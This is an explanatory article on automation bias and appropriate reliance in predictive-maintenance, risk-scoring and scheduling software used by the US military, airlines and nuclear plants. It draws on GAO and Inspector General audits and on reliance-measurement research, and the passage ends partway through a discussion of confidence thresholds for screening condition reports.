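# Automation bias in predictive maintenance and risk-scoring tools used in defense, aerospace and nuclear operations

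## What the tools do and what it means to defer to them

Predictive maintenance means servicing equipment when data on its condition suggest a coming failure, rather than at fixed intervals or after a breakdown. Armed forces, airlines, shipyards and nuclear plants are adopting software that makes these predictions, along with related software that scores the risk of faults and proposes maintenance schedules. A qualified person usually makes the final decision. Suppose a maintainer, someone qualified to inspect, repair and release equipment for use, has just checked a helicopter gearbox. The oil is clean, the magnetic plug that catches metal particles is bare, and the gearbox runs without unusual noise, so the maintainer thinks it is healthy. But the software has issued an alert, based on vibration readings, to replace the gearbox.

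Either choice may be a mistake. Removing a sound gearbox uses up a spare and days of labour, while flying with a failing one can kill the crew. *Military Readiness* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes an AH-64 Apache helicopter whose sensors detected a malfunction in a nose gearbox that might have failed within a few hours. The commander responsible for Army aviation equipment said the early detection may have saved two lives. The case is a good reason to take such alerts seriously, but the maintainer also needs to know how often they are right, which one case can't show. A later section works through the calculation that uses this figure.

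### Servicing a part that still works

GAO illustrates three approaches to maintenance with a vehicle tyre. Under reactive maintenance, the crew runs the tyre until it fails, which may happen at speed, damage the suspension and injure people. Under preventive maintenance, the crew replaces it every 30,000 miles or three years, whatever its condition. Predictive maintenance combines sensor readings with historical data to choose a replacement time late enough to avoid waste but early enough to avoid a blowout. A single aircraft or vehicle can use all three approaches on different parts. Predictive maintenance doesn't require AI. GAO's definition covers any use of condition monitoring or historical data to anticipate maintenance needs, so an alert may come from a machine-learning model or from a simple limit on a vibration reading.

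Predictive maintenance changes the evidence a maintainer acts on. A burst tyre plainly needs replacing, and a fixed schedule leaves little room for dispute. Acting on a prediction means relying on an inference about a part that still works, and officials from all four US military services told GAO that overburdened staff hesitate to do maintenance on something that is not broken yet. Some of that hesitation is to be expected, because an early warning is most valuable when nothing looks, sounds or feels wrong, which is also when an experienced person is most likely to think it mistaken.

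### Failure prediction, risk scoring and scheduling

A failure-prediction tool takes in sensor readings, fault codes and repair history. It produces an alert, which military documents often call a prompt, or an estimate of how long a part will last. Someone must then decide whether to replace the part, inspect it further, keep watching it or dismiss the alert. That person may not be the first to interpret the output. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026), a book chapter on industrial predictive maintenance, includes a case on how service technicians and data analysts interact around an AI system for spotting outliers. If an analyst interprets the output first, the technician may be deferring to the analyst's reading as much as to the output itself.

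Risk-scoring tools give a fault report, plant state or work plan a number, colour or class to show how serious it is. In a nuclear plant, the input may be a condition report, which is a worker's written report of a possible problem that other staff then screen for importance. It may also be the list of pumps and valves currently out of service. Software called a risk monitor uses this list to recalculate the plant's accident risk as staff take equipment offline. Staff then decide how urgently to treat the problem, or whether the planned work can go ahead and with what precautions.

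Scheduling tools take a list of jobs, with their due dates, crews, parts and workspace, and propose an order of work. A planner accepts, rearranges or rejects the plan. A schedule is harder to judge right or wrong than a gearbox alert, because a poor schedule may be workable but worse than another that nobody drew up. A schedule can also pass on earlier mistakes, such as a false alert or a mistakenly low risk score, while the planner sees only a sensible-looking sequence of jobs.

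### Names for the errors

Automation bias is giving a tool's output more weight than its accuracy warrants instead of checking other evidence. It leads to errors of commission and omission. A commission error is acting on a tool's wrong advice despite available contrary evidence, such as when a maintainer follows the tool and removes a healthy gearbox even though its oil is clean. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not report it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) applies the same terms to missile defence and other automated systems, and includes a case in which bias against the automation caused the harm.

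The opposite failure is under-reliance, or disuse, which means ignoring or overriding a tool when following it would have been better. An override is a recorded decision not to do what the tool recommends, and it may be wise or foolish. Appropriate reliance means following the tool's advice when it is right and keeping one's own judgement when the advice is wrong. The table applies these terms to the gearbox.

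| | The maintainer follows the alert | The maintainer overrides the alert |
|---|---|---|
| **The alert is right** | Appropriate reliance: a failing gearbox comes out in time | Under-reliance: a failing gearbox stays in the aircraft |
| **The alert is wrong** | Commission error, if contrary evidence was available: a healthy gearbox comes out | Appropriate reliance: a healthy gearbox stays in |

A maintainer can make the right decision by luck. For example, someone who replaces the part after every alert will appear to perform perfectly as long as the alerts are correct. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, therefore defines appropriate reliance more strictly, as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

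The table does not cover cases where the tool gives no alert. If the gearbox is sound, the absence of an alert does no harm. If it is failing, the maintainer may still find the fault through ordinary inspection. Missing it because no alert came is an omission error. GAO reports that condition monitoring on a US Marine Corps truck found a fault serious enough to merit a dashboard warning light, but the light had not alerted anyone. A driver who took the absence of a warning as proof that the truck was sound would have kept driving. These errors are hard to count because a log of alerts and overrides has no entry for an alert that never came. The distinction between wrong advice and no alert is a little less clear for risk scores. A low score on a serious condition report is wrong advice, but it may also lead people to look no further.

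Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its reliability justifies. It describes a habit over many cases, not the outcome of one, so it does not fit into a cell either. A complacent maintainer can go for months without an error. A supervisor can fairly call someone complacent only after saying how much checking a tool of that reliability requires.

### How researchers came to the idea

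Research on automation bias began in aviation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulator study in which the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues presented pilots with an engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% did so, compared with 25% of pilots using a traditional checklist. In 1998 Mosier, Linda Skitka and others defined automation bias as the omission and commission errors that follow when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", that is, as a mental shortcut. On this view, pilots accept the computer's answer because doing so is less work than cross-checking the instruments, not necessarily because they think highly of the computer.

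In 2000, Skitka and colleagues found only a weak link between commission errors and a belief that computers make better decisions. Earlier work by Skitka had found a strong link, but in that experiment all the relevant data were easy to reach. As Jovchevski and colleagues report it, the explanation is that beliefs about the machine matter most when checking is easy, while effort and vigilance matter more as the evidence gets harder to obtain. In much of maintenance, the evidence is hard to obtain. Checking a gearbox alert properly, for example, may mean opening a cowling and drawing an oil sample.

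In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley widened the subject with four terms. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarises them as use, misuse (relying too much), disuse (relying too little) and abuse (imposing automation without regard to the people it affects). Parasuraman and Riley considered disuse as much a failure as misuse. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists several causes of disuse, including an inflated view of one's own ability, distrust left over from a machine's past errors and output that is hard to interpret.

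GAO reports that the crew of the US Navy destroyer USS Mason did not act on the prompts during the first shipboard trial of predictive maintenance. This was disuse, or something close to it. Incorrect algorithms were among the causes of the crew's scepticism, so some of the refusals were probably sound rather than cases of under-reliance. In a second trial on the same ship, with corrected algorithms and some coaching, the crew acted on the prompts at a higher rate. That is an improvement only to the extent that the prompts they acted on were right.

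Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey brought complacency and automation bias into one account in 2010. Research on complacency had mostly studied people monitoring a system for malfunctions, while research on automation bias had mostly studied people taking advice. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that both depend on how people divide their attention. A person with several tasks gives less attention to whatever seems to be working reliably. In the gearbox case, the person checks the raw vibration trace and the oil sample less often, and so misses faults that the software missed and evidence that an alert is false. Since the tool is usually right, skipping the check usually does no harm, which encourages the person to skip it again. A conspicuous failure makes that less likely. They concluded that experts are susceptible as well as novices, and that training and instructions do not reliably prevent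 either problem.

In this account, automation bias tends to grow when a tool recommends a specific action instead of supporting the person's own analysis, and when it doesn't show a confidence level for each case. An alert reading "replace gearbox" is worse on both counts than a vibration trend with a margin of error.

Parasuraman and Manzey also described complacency and bias as responses to overtrust, and a person who trusts a tool too much may look at contrary evidence and still follow the tool. They acknowledged that there was little evidence to show whether people who make such errors give the contrary reading too little weight or never really take it in. A later review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, found automation bias in medical tasks even when people did one task at a time. Competition between tasks therefore cannot be the whole cause, though someone with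 only one task can still choose not to look.

### The evidence as of 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools. The report, written with guidance from over 100 independent experts, covers general-purpose AI, so it applies to maintenance software only by extension. Earlier studies of aviation and monitoring tasks showed that people overlooked problems that older automation failed to flag and acted on its incorrect advice. Similar evidence now exists for AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. How strong the bias is and how long it lasts appear to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

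In a randomised experiment, 2,784 people annotated material with the help of AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, and people with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. Mosier and Skitka's shortcut account would predict the first result, and the second fits overtrust. The two explanations seem compatible.

Bengio and colleagues also cite a clinical study in which doctors were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without assistance after several months of working with AI. If something similar happens to maintainers, their judgement becomes a weaker check on the tool over time. Bengio and colleagues suggest greater accountability, systems that keep users mentally engaged, and "reliance drills" in which organisations test staff for over-reliance, but they warn that the usefulness of these remedies depends heavily on context.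 Researchers have little access to records of real use, and few studies follow people for long.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to qualified people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared studies that found automation bias with studies that did not. Five of those that found it had recruited online crowdworkers for tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Three others used domain experts on tasks that matched their real work, and found much weaker evidence. All four studies that found no bias also had experts doing suitable tasks. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to review the advice properly. However, these are small numbers, and the 1992 pilots were professionals faced with an engine fire. Even so, a plant manager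 should not apply an error rate from crowdworkers to reactor operators.

### Why agreement proves little

Suppose a squadron's records show that maintainers acted on 96 of the last 100 alerts. That figure doesn't show whether they obeyed the tool blindly or whether the software was introduced successfully. If the maintainers had already reached the same conclusion as the tool in 90 of the cases, they would have done the same work without it. Only the other ten cases are evidence of how much they relied on the tool, and they followed it in six of those.

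Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build this into their definition. A person's reliance level is

γ = Pr(a = t | t ≠ h),

where a is the final action, t is the tool's recommendation and h is the person's own. It is the probability of going with the tool given that the two disagree. For the squadron γ is 0.6, not 0.96. When person and tool agree, the quantity has no value at all.

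The ten disagreements also need sorting by who was right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) uses a scheme by Schemmer and colleagues that yields two proportions. Suppose the tool was right in five of the ten cases and the maintainers switched to its answer in four of them. Their relative AI reliance is 0.8. If the maintainers were right in the other five and kept their own answer in three, their relative self-reliance is 0.6. Ideally both would be 1. A programme that tracks only caught errors misses the first proportion, so *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* calls for measuring both whether people catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone. Neither proportion can be calculated unless someone recorded the maintainer's judgement before the alert could influence it. A rule that requires this record is called a judge-first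 procedure.

Following wrong advice may not be a sign of bias. Guo and colleagues object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, the one in the table above, because it judges each decision by its outcome. Suppose a maintainer and a tool disagree 100 times, the tool is right 70 times, both kinds of mistake are equally serious, and the maintainer has no information that helps tell the good alerts from the bad. The best policy is to follow all 100 alerts and be wrong 30 times. Following 70 of them at random would give only 58 correct decisions on average. Yet under the usual definition, the better policy counts as 30 instances of over-reliance. Guo and colleagues point to experiments with the same contradiction. People with AI advice did worse than the AI alone, which suggests they followed it too little, yet most of the measured loss came from accepting wrong advice. Guo and colleagues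 compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and they distinguish the loss from following the tool too often or too rarely overall from the loss due to following it in the wrong cases. The table is still useful for describing a single decision, but judging the maintainer requires looking at a series of them.

Identifying automation bias also requires asking what the maintainer could have known. Jovchevski and colleagues count an error as automation bias only if contradicting evidence was accessible, meaning that a person with the expertise the role requires could have recognised it with reasonable effort. An unreasonable workload can make the evidence inaccessible. They distinguish weak bias, in which the person never consults the evidence, from strong bias, in which the person knows of it and follows the tool anyway. A maintainer who replaces the gearbox without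 checking the oil risks weak bias. The maintainer at the start of this section has already checked it, so following a false alert could be strong bias.

A sceptic can argue that strong bias is not really bias, because people who abandon their own view were not very sure of it, and deferring to a tool with a good record is then rational. Jovchevski and colleagues grant that deference can be rational when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people on something they cannot verify. But they hold that trust is excessive when it goes beyond what the system can do, however unsure the person feels. In their example, a loan officer has doubts about an applicant and knows that the scoring system's data underrepresent people with that kind of income, but defers to the system anyway. The example is persuasive because the officer had a specific reason to doubt the score. A maintainer who knows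 that the developers trained the model on a different gearbox would be in the same position.

Their experimental example is less clear-cut. In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists replaced their own estimate with the AI's in 67 of 560 cases. The switch improved accuracy in 29 of those cases, and in the other 38 the pathologists abandoned a correct estimate for wrong advice. Jovchevski and colleagues class the 38 as strong bias. By Guo and colleagues' reasoning, no single switch can be classed that way, though a group does have a problem if switching makes its estimates worse more often than better.

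Some deference has little to do with trust. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers did not think risk-assessment tools particularly reliable but preferred to use them because doing so lowered their own professional risk. A maintainer may likewise reason that nobody gets into trouble for replacing a gearbox the software flagged. The log entry will look the same as if the maintainer had checked the oil and decided that the software was probably right.

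## Putting failure prediction into aircraft and ship maintenance

A maintainer sees an alert near the end of a process in which engineers, analysts, supply staff and planners can each stop or change it. To find out why nobody acted on an alert, an organisation has to look at the whole process, because the maintainer may have had little influence on the outcome.

### One alert from sensor to release

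In April 2018 a hydraulic pump failed on a US Air Force KC-135 tanker landing at Rota, Spain. The base had no spare, so the aircraft waited five days for repairs. Federal News Network's *Air Force has high hopes AI can boost aircraft readiness* reports that this happened with the same pump two dozen times in four years. The Air Force put the cost of the downtime at $6.6 million, about $275,000 each time. A warning a week earlier, at the tanker's home base, would have been very valuable.

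Suppose software could give that warning. It might use pressure readings from the pump. GAO reports that on older aircraft with few sensors, the Air Force supplements the readings with historical data, such as how long earlier pumps lasted. A model uses the data to estimate the pump's remaining life, say 60 flight hours, give or take 25. The software issues an alert if the risk exceeds a threshold that engineers have set, such as a 10% chance of failure before the next planned stop. A maintainer then inspects the pump. If the maintainer agrees with the alert, someone orders a part, a planner opens a work order, the crew fits the new pump, and a qualified person releases the aircraft for flight.

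| Step | Who can stop or change the case | What speaks for automating the step |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Whoever downloads the data | Automatic transfer saves labour and leaves fewer gaps |
| Model and estimate of remaining life | Engineers and analysts who check the model | Nobody can compare thousands of readings across a fleet by eye |
| Threshold and alert | Engineers who set the threshold, and any analyst who screens alerts | Every aircraft gets the same rule |
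| Inspection | The maintainer | Reaching the part may take days or risk damage |
| Parts order | Supply staff | Some parts take years to arrive, so an early order helps |
| Work order | The planner or supervisor | Software can fit the job into a planned stop |
| Release for use | The qualified person who signs | Software can check that the records are complete |

The case for automation is strongest for analysis and weakest for the release signature, which exists so that a particular person answers for the work. GAO describes a shorted wire in a B-1 bomber that a contractor's analysis located after maintainers had been unable to find it. Air Force officials thought the analysis might have saved up to hundreds of hours of work.

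The threshold affects how a maintainer should read the alert. If the threshold is 10% and the model is accurate, a pump that has only just triggered an alert will last until the next planned stop nine times out of ten, so a maintainer who inspects it and expects it to last will usually be right. Replacing it may still be sensible if a failure in Spain costs far more than an early replacement at home. If the alert reads only "replace pump", a maintainer who sees nine sound pumps in a row may conclude that the software is broken.

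Sometimes the data never reach the model. Army officials told GAO that they had too few portable computers for downloading data and no solution for obsolete memory cards in some aircraft. Navy ships have limited bandwidth for sending data ashore, and the Navy had increased sensor readings from once an hour to once a second. If a pump's data don't arrive, the model won't issue an alert, and the pump may look healthy on the maintainer's screen unless the screen shows the date of the last reading.

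Supply problems can also prevent a repair even when everyone else accepts the alert. Military units normally hand in a broken part to get a replacement, but the pump in this example still works. The Air Force and Navy had to arrange exceptions to this rule for their pilot projects. The Air Force also chose KC-135 components for prediction because it had enough spares, but after three years it had none left for them. A log that records only "no action" will therefore mix alerts that maintainers overrode with cases where no part was available. Measuring under-reliance requires recording the two separately, preferably with little extra paperwork, since maintainers at one site GAO visited said that documenting predictive work separately already took time from more urgent jobs.

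### From the 2002 policy to the 2022 audits

The US Department of Defense spends nearly $90 billion a year on maintaining weapon systems and has long wanted to predict failures. In a 2002 memorandum, it told the services to develop the technology under the name Condition-Based Maintenance Plus (CBM+). The DoD Inspector General's *Condition Based Maintenance-Plus* (2003) discussed the plan to build sensors and diagnostic equipment into new weapons and, where cost-effective, into old ones. In 2007 the department told each service to name a single office to coordinate the work and monitor the outcomes.

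The Army began fitting sensors to Apache helicopters in 2005, and by 2022 all its Apaches and Black Hawks had predictive maintenance technology. Yet the Army did not regularly use predictions to replace parts or defer preventive maintenance on any of its aircraft, and some Army officials still considered the approach somewhat experimental. The Air Force started its predictive maintenance effort in 2016 and applied prediction to a few KC-135 components in 2019. The Navy had tested how a crew responded to prompts on only one ship, the USS Mason.

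The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Defense’s Implementation of Predictive Maintenance Strategies* (2022) was meant to assess whether selected programmes had met their goals for cost and availability. The auditors had to drop that question during planning because they found no fully implemented programme to examine. They counted a programme as fully implemented if a service regularly replaced parts based on forecasts, outside a test or pilot project. No US weapon system met that definition in June 2022, and GAO repeated the finding in December.

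This failure of adoption isn't good evidence of disuse by maintainers. The Inspector General listed inaccurate or unusable data and algorithms, limited money and a habit of running equipment until it failed. GAO added parts shortages and the lack of a single office with enough authority and staff. If maintainers never receive a usable alert or can't get the part, their failure to act doesn't show that they rely on the tool too little.

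The Inspector General also found that the services had no standard way to distinguish parts removed because of a forecast from parts removed for other reasons. This prevents a basic check on the software. A repair shop that opens a removed pump can see whether the pump was wearing out, but unless the services know which pumps were removed because of an alert, they can't use the shop's findings to measure how often the alerts were right.

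GAO made 16 recommendations, four for each service. It asked each service to put one office in charge, write a plan, adopt measures of success, and monitor and report the results. GAO has since closed nine as implemented. Seven were still open as of its latest updates, in January 2026.

| | One office in charge | Implementation plan | Measures and goals | Monitoring and reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
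| **Army** | Closed | Closed | Open | Open |
| **Marine Corps** | Closed | Open | Open | Open |
| **Navy** | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| **Air Force** | Closed | Closed | Open | Open |

The Army and Air Force have each put an office in charge and written a plan, but neither has convinced GAO that it can tell whether the predictions work. The Army expects to develop measures in 2027. The Air Force promised measures by December 2025 and monitoring procedures by June 2026, but as of January 2026 it had not updated GAO on either.

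The Navy has done the most to measure results. It tracks scheduled and unscheduled maintenance hours per flight hour and the average time between failures, and since April 2025 it has required annual reporting, with a dashboard to display the results. These measures are better than those in its early pilot projects, which set goals for the mix of maintenance work. For example, the Navy wanted to cut reactive maintenance on the F/A-18 fighter to 20% of the total and increase predictive maintenance by 26%. A squadron could move towards the predictive maintenance goal by replacing parts whenever the tool prompted it to, even if the parts were sound. The average time between failures wouldn't reveal this waste either, though a rise in scheduled maintenance hours might.

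### Systems in use in 2025 and 2026

The C-130J transport aircraft shows why maintainers might want a failure-prediction tool. It records data from its engines, avionics and flight controls, but the Air Force didn't buy access to the detailed data because it believed the aircraft could largely diagnose itself. Maintainers instead got something like a car's "check engine" light. *How airmen working on C-130s are leading a 'revolution' in aircraft maintenance* (Roza, 2026) describes the resulting practice of "swaptronics", in which airmen replace the part most likely to be at fault, then the next most likely if that doesn't work. The parts often cost tens of thousands of dollars. Aaron Cordroch, a retired master sergeant, described a case where maintainers replaced every part in a system.

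Cordroch helped develop the Advanced Maintenance Analytics and Troubleshooting System (AMATS), which lets maintainers read the C-130J's fault data, find what broke and why, and forecast when it might break again. Roza reports that AMATS has saved $180 million in maintenance costs and could save billions as it spreads. Comparing how many removed parts the repair shops found to be healthy before and after AMATS would test this claim directly. Maintainers practicing swaptronics can waste many parts without any advice from software, so a tool should be compared with what they did before it arrived. Even a tool that makes a fair number of errors could be a large improvement.

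Diagnosis also gives maintainers better feedback than prediction. A wrong diagnosis is usually obvious because the fault remains after the repair. If maintainers replace a working pump because of a prediction, the aircraft flies normally before and after, whether or not the prediction was right. A crew that uses AMATS for troubleshooting may therefore learn when to trust its diagnoses but not learn much about its predictions.

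Lockheed Martin, which makes the C-130J, sells its own analysis. Its *Analytics Services* (2023) advertises software that suggests which fault codes to investigate and which to monitor on later flights, and its *HercFusion* promotes AI that identifies unnecessary troubleshooting. A maintainer who wrongly accepts advice to do less work leaves a fault in the aircraft, while needlessly replacing a part mostly wastes money and time.

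The analytics company SAS describes a C-130 system that learns from maintenance results. If, for example, 80% of the parts replaced for a given fault code turn out to be in good order, the system will recommend more troubleshooting before replacement. It also learns when a customer rejects its suggestion and does something else. The design is sensible, but it depends on repair shops testing the removed parts and on crews sometimes disagreeing with the system. If crews replace whatever part the software recommends and nobody examines the old one, wrong advice will look successful in the data.

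For the wider fleet, the Air Force has PANDA, the Predictive Analytics and Decision Assistant, which its Rapid Sustainment Office developed with the company C3 AI. DefenseScoop's *Air Force selects AI-enabled predictive maintenance program as system of record* (2023) reported that the service had made PANDA its official system for predictive maintenance. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *PANDA* page describes two machine learning methods. One analyzes the failure history of components, and the other analyzes aircraft sensor data to detect degrading components.

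A maintainer who has evidence against an alert needs to know whether the prediction came from failure history or from the part's own sensor readings. A prediction from failure history concerns pumps of a certain age or use in general, so a maintainer who has just tested a particular pump has evidence that the model lacked. If the prediction came from that pump's pressure readings, it may already account for what the test would show. In its simplest form, prediction from failure history differs little from preventive maintenance with a better-chosen interval. Mullen's *New maintenance program to save Fairchild, Air Force millions* describes a KC-135 base that began replacing parts when they reached an estimated life expectancy.

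*Rapid Sustainment Office’s CBM+ artificial intelligence toolkit earns Air Force System of Record designation* (Hardin, 2023) reports that PANDA served 16 types of aircraft and routinely generated over 30,000 recommendations and alerts. Hardin, writing for the office that runs the programme, didn't say what period that number covered, how many alerts crews followed or how many proved right. Later that year, the same office asked a team of junior Air Force staff how to get PANDA used more. *ATAC seeks to improve the utilization of PANDA* (Kline) quotes a team member as saying, "The tool is great, but we found reasons why it isn't being used". The team's proposals included a pilot programme, clearer measures of success, better criteria for choosing parts and a review of the data analysis. The last two suggest that the team didn't blame only reluctant users.

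The Air Force has since raised the ceiling on its contract with C3 AI from $100 million to $450 million, with work possible until October 2029, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Air Force $450M AI Contract*. It has also awarded StandardAero a deal to apply the company's Maintenance Insight tools to the F100-220, a fighter engine, according to Singsit (2026) in *StandardAero wins USAF predictive maintenance deal for F100-220 engines*.

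The Navy has used the Hornet Health Assessment and Readiness Tool on the F/A-18 since 2019 and predictive maintenance on H-1 helicopters since fiscal year 2016. It began its shipboard work on the USS Mason in 2020 and added two more destroyers in 2022. The Marine Corps started with ten each of two kinds of truck in 2020 and planned to equip up to 300. In November 2024 the Navy told GAO that it and the Marine Corps were still running pilot studies on aircraft, ships and ground vehicles, partly to work out what to measure. It also argued that some weapon systems are poor candidates for prediction. That seems right, since a cheap part whose failure does little harm may not justify a sensor or the time spent deciding whether to trust it.

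### Measured results and claimed savings

The best evidence that an alert was right is the faulty part itself, which someone can examine. Predictive maintenance on the H-1 helicopters led crews to contaminated and cracked bearings, which they replaced before they failed. The Navy also estimated that replacing faulty components avoided 29 emergency landings, but that estimate depends on what would have happened if the helicopters had kept flying with those components.

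Most of the reported savings are estimates of that second kind. The Army told GAO that prediction had avoided $215 million in costs on Black Hawk helicopters over six years and freed 5,324 maintenance hours. For Chinooks it reported $24 million and 6,237 hours. That is about $40,000 for each hour freed on the Black Hawk and under $4,000 on the Chinook, so labour can't account for most of the money. Parts and avoided damage may account for it, but those savings depend on how many of the replaced parts would have failed. If an analyst assumes that every alert was correct, each false alarm adds to the estimated savings. Army aviation officials said they could attest to the benefits but lacked the measures and historical data to demonstrate cause and effect.

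Comparing events before and after a tool's introduction is more informative. On several types of Navy jet, episodes in which aircrew suffered from problems such as low oxygen or loss of cabin pressure rose from 13 in fiscal year 2010 to 165 in 2017. After the Navy introduced its Hornet tool in 2019, the number fell by about 80%. The tool may not account for the whole drop, because after such a sharp rise the Navy had every reason to try other remedies too.

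The Marine Corps reported that 18 months of predictive maintenance on its amphibious vehicles cut maintenance hours by 69% and time out of service by 32%, but raised availability by only 6%. A unit that saves hours can lose staff, because the services use maintenance hours to decide how many people it needs. An Army transportation company in Hawaii saved 6,100 hours in a year by adjusting jobs such as oil changes, and the Army had to exempt it from staff cuts. Without such exemptions, units that use these tools successfully could have fewer people to check alerts.

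Forecasts from vendors and programme offices are even weaker evidence. Quantum Zeitgeist reports that PANDA could raise aircraft availability by up to 25%. More than three years after PANDA became the official system, Aviation Week's *U.S. Air Force’s New Sustainment Plan* described the service's readiness rates as "stubbornly low". Any benefit is not yet obvious in the fleet as a whole, but this doesn't show that PANDA fails, because old aircraft and missing spares could keep readiness low even if every alert were right.

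### When a sensor replaces an inspection

Airlines have used condition data for longer than most of the military. *Comparative Vacuum Monitoring Solutions* (2023) is a technical note by researchers at Georgia Tech and Delta Air Lines on what the Air Force's KC-46A tanker programme could learn from Delta. According to the note, engine monitoring began as early as the 1970s because engines are expensive to repair, and it is now standard in the industry. Sensors record engine readings in different phases of flight, and engineers look for changes over time. For example, an engine that runs hotter than it used to at the same thrust may be wearing out, and the airline can plan its removal instead of cancelling a flight. Manufacturers use the data too. Mwanalushi reports in *Pratt & Whitney's Evolving Approach To Engine Health Data* that the engine maker is expanding its use of health data but still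 faces challenges.

The commercial results sound better than the military ones, though they too come mostly from the companies concerned. GAO cites one airline's claim that its prompts are valid more than 95% of the time. "Valid" could mean that the part was about to fail, or only that a mechanic found something worth fixing. The figure also leaves out failures that came without a prompt, so an airline could raise it by issuing prompts only in the clearest cases and missing more failures. Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* reported in October 2026 that false alerts are still a problem for civil maintenance companies. Federal News Network credits condition-based maintenance with a $500 million reduction in Delta's stock of spare parts, whereas the Air Force ran out of spares for its KC-135 project. These results are compatible, because an airline that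 can predict failures needs fewer spares in stock, but a fleet that starts with a shortage must first find parts for all the replacements it has brought forward.

An advisory alert supplements scheduled inspections, so if the software misses a fault, the next inspection may still find it. Replacing the inspection with a sensor reading removes that protection, but it is also the source of much of the saving. The technical note cites a white paper's finding that up to 90% of scheduled maintenance tasks turn up nothing. Those tasks still provide evidence that the aircraft is sound, and the programme's value may lie in the few inspections that find a crack.

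Delta used comparative vacuum sensors to replace one structural inspection for cracks. Each sensor sits on the metal and contains tiny channels under vacuum. A crack beneath it lets air leak in, which a technician can detect with a handheld meter. The earlier inspection took several days in a hangar, with some risk of damaging the parts crews removed to gain access. The sensor check takes about 15 minutes per connector.

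The note describes three stages, called "crawl, walk, run". In the crawl stage, crews carry out every inspection as written and use sensor readings as additional information. In the walk stage, readings determine when someone should inspect by hand, and a reading may count as the inspection if the regulator has accepted it as an alternative. In the run stage, sensors monitor the structure continuously and crews do maintenance only when the data show a need.

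When a sensor reading replaces a physical inspection, automation bias is no longer mainly a matter of the maintainer's judgment, because the maintainer may be unable to check the reading without opening up the aircraft. The engineers and regulators who accepted the replacement have already decided how far to rely on the sensor for every aircraft covered. If they overestimated its reliability, even a conscientious maintainer may miss a crack.

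They therefore need stronger evidence than they would for an advisory alert. In March 2022 the US Federal Aviation Administration approved vacuum sensors for inspecting the structure that supports the Wi-Fi antenna on the Boeing 737-800. According to the note, this was the first and, at the time, only such approval of a sensor for detecting cracks. Delta had flown the sensors for over a million flight hours without a functional failure, which shows that they last but not that they find cracks. Sandia National Laboratories ran over 200 fatigue tests on aluminium sheets, in which the sensors exceeded the detection goal and gave no reported false alarms. If each of 200 tests was one independent chance of a false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, which could mean a fair number of needless hangar visits across a large fleet.

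For the KC-46A, the note recommends starting with a few aircraft and comparing the readings with the results of existing manual inspections. It suggests that engineers first collect the readings separately, without adding a step to the maintenance task. This would also keep inspectors from seeing the readings and being influenced by them. But a few fairly new tankers may have no cracks in the monitored places. Sensors and inspectors could then agree for years without showing whether the sensors would detect a crack. That evidence would have to come from older aircraft or from laboratory specimens with known cracks.

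## Putting risk scores and automated scheduling into nuclear plants and shipyards

Delta's vacuum sensors took over one inspection of one structure. Some nuclear plants have given software the much broader job of rating the problems their workers report, based on the text of each report. At the most automated plants, some reports never reach the committee that used to rate them. Other software calculates how much risk a maintenance job adds, or proposes when to do it. Shipyards have also begun to use scheduling software.

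### Screening 10,000 reports a year

US nuclear plants must promptly find and correct "conditions adverse to quality", roughly, problems that could affect safety. Workers write a condition report about anything that might be one, from a cracked pavement to an unsafe state of the plant. A typical plant may receive 10,000 or more of these reports a year, according to *CAP Intelligent Advisor*, a description of one utility's system by the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association.

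*Automating Corrective Action Programs in the Nuclear Industry* (2022) describes how nuclear plants usually handle reports of problems. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) hired Nuclearn, a company that sells AI to nuclear plants, to write this guidance. The manager of the person who wrote the report checks it first. A screening committee then rates its severity, assigns it to a group and decides what work should follow, and a group of senior managers reviews the result. Severity takes the most discussion. About 80% of reports usually fall into the lowest severity class and only 1% into the highest.

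Screening reports by hand is expensive. At one utility that EPRI surveyed, screening about 9,000 reports a year cost $1.01 million, or $112 a report. Five or six people met four times a week, with input from 20 to 30 others. The results also vary, because workers describe the same fault in different words and reviewers differ in experience. Rating a trivial report too high wastes engineers' time, and rating a serious one too low can leave a fault in the plant, as happened at Davis-Besse in Ohio, where people rated the reports without AI.

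### How a confidence threshold decides what people read

A text classifier learns from a plant's past reports and the ratings that committees gave them. A keyword list is simpler but can flag the wrong reports. In EPRI's example, a rule treats any mention of high-pressure safety injection, an emergency cooling system, as a sign of a safety problem, so it flags a report that an operator was late for a training session about that system. A trained model takes the other words into account and attaches a confidence figure to each rating. If the confidence is above a threshold the plant has chosen, the rating stands and the report skips the committee. Otherwise people read it as before.

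EPRI sets the threshold by comparing costs. Let V be the saving from a correct automatic rating and C the cost of a wrong one. If the model is right with probability p, automating the report saves pV on average and costs (1 − p)C. The two are equal when

p = C / (C + V).

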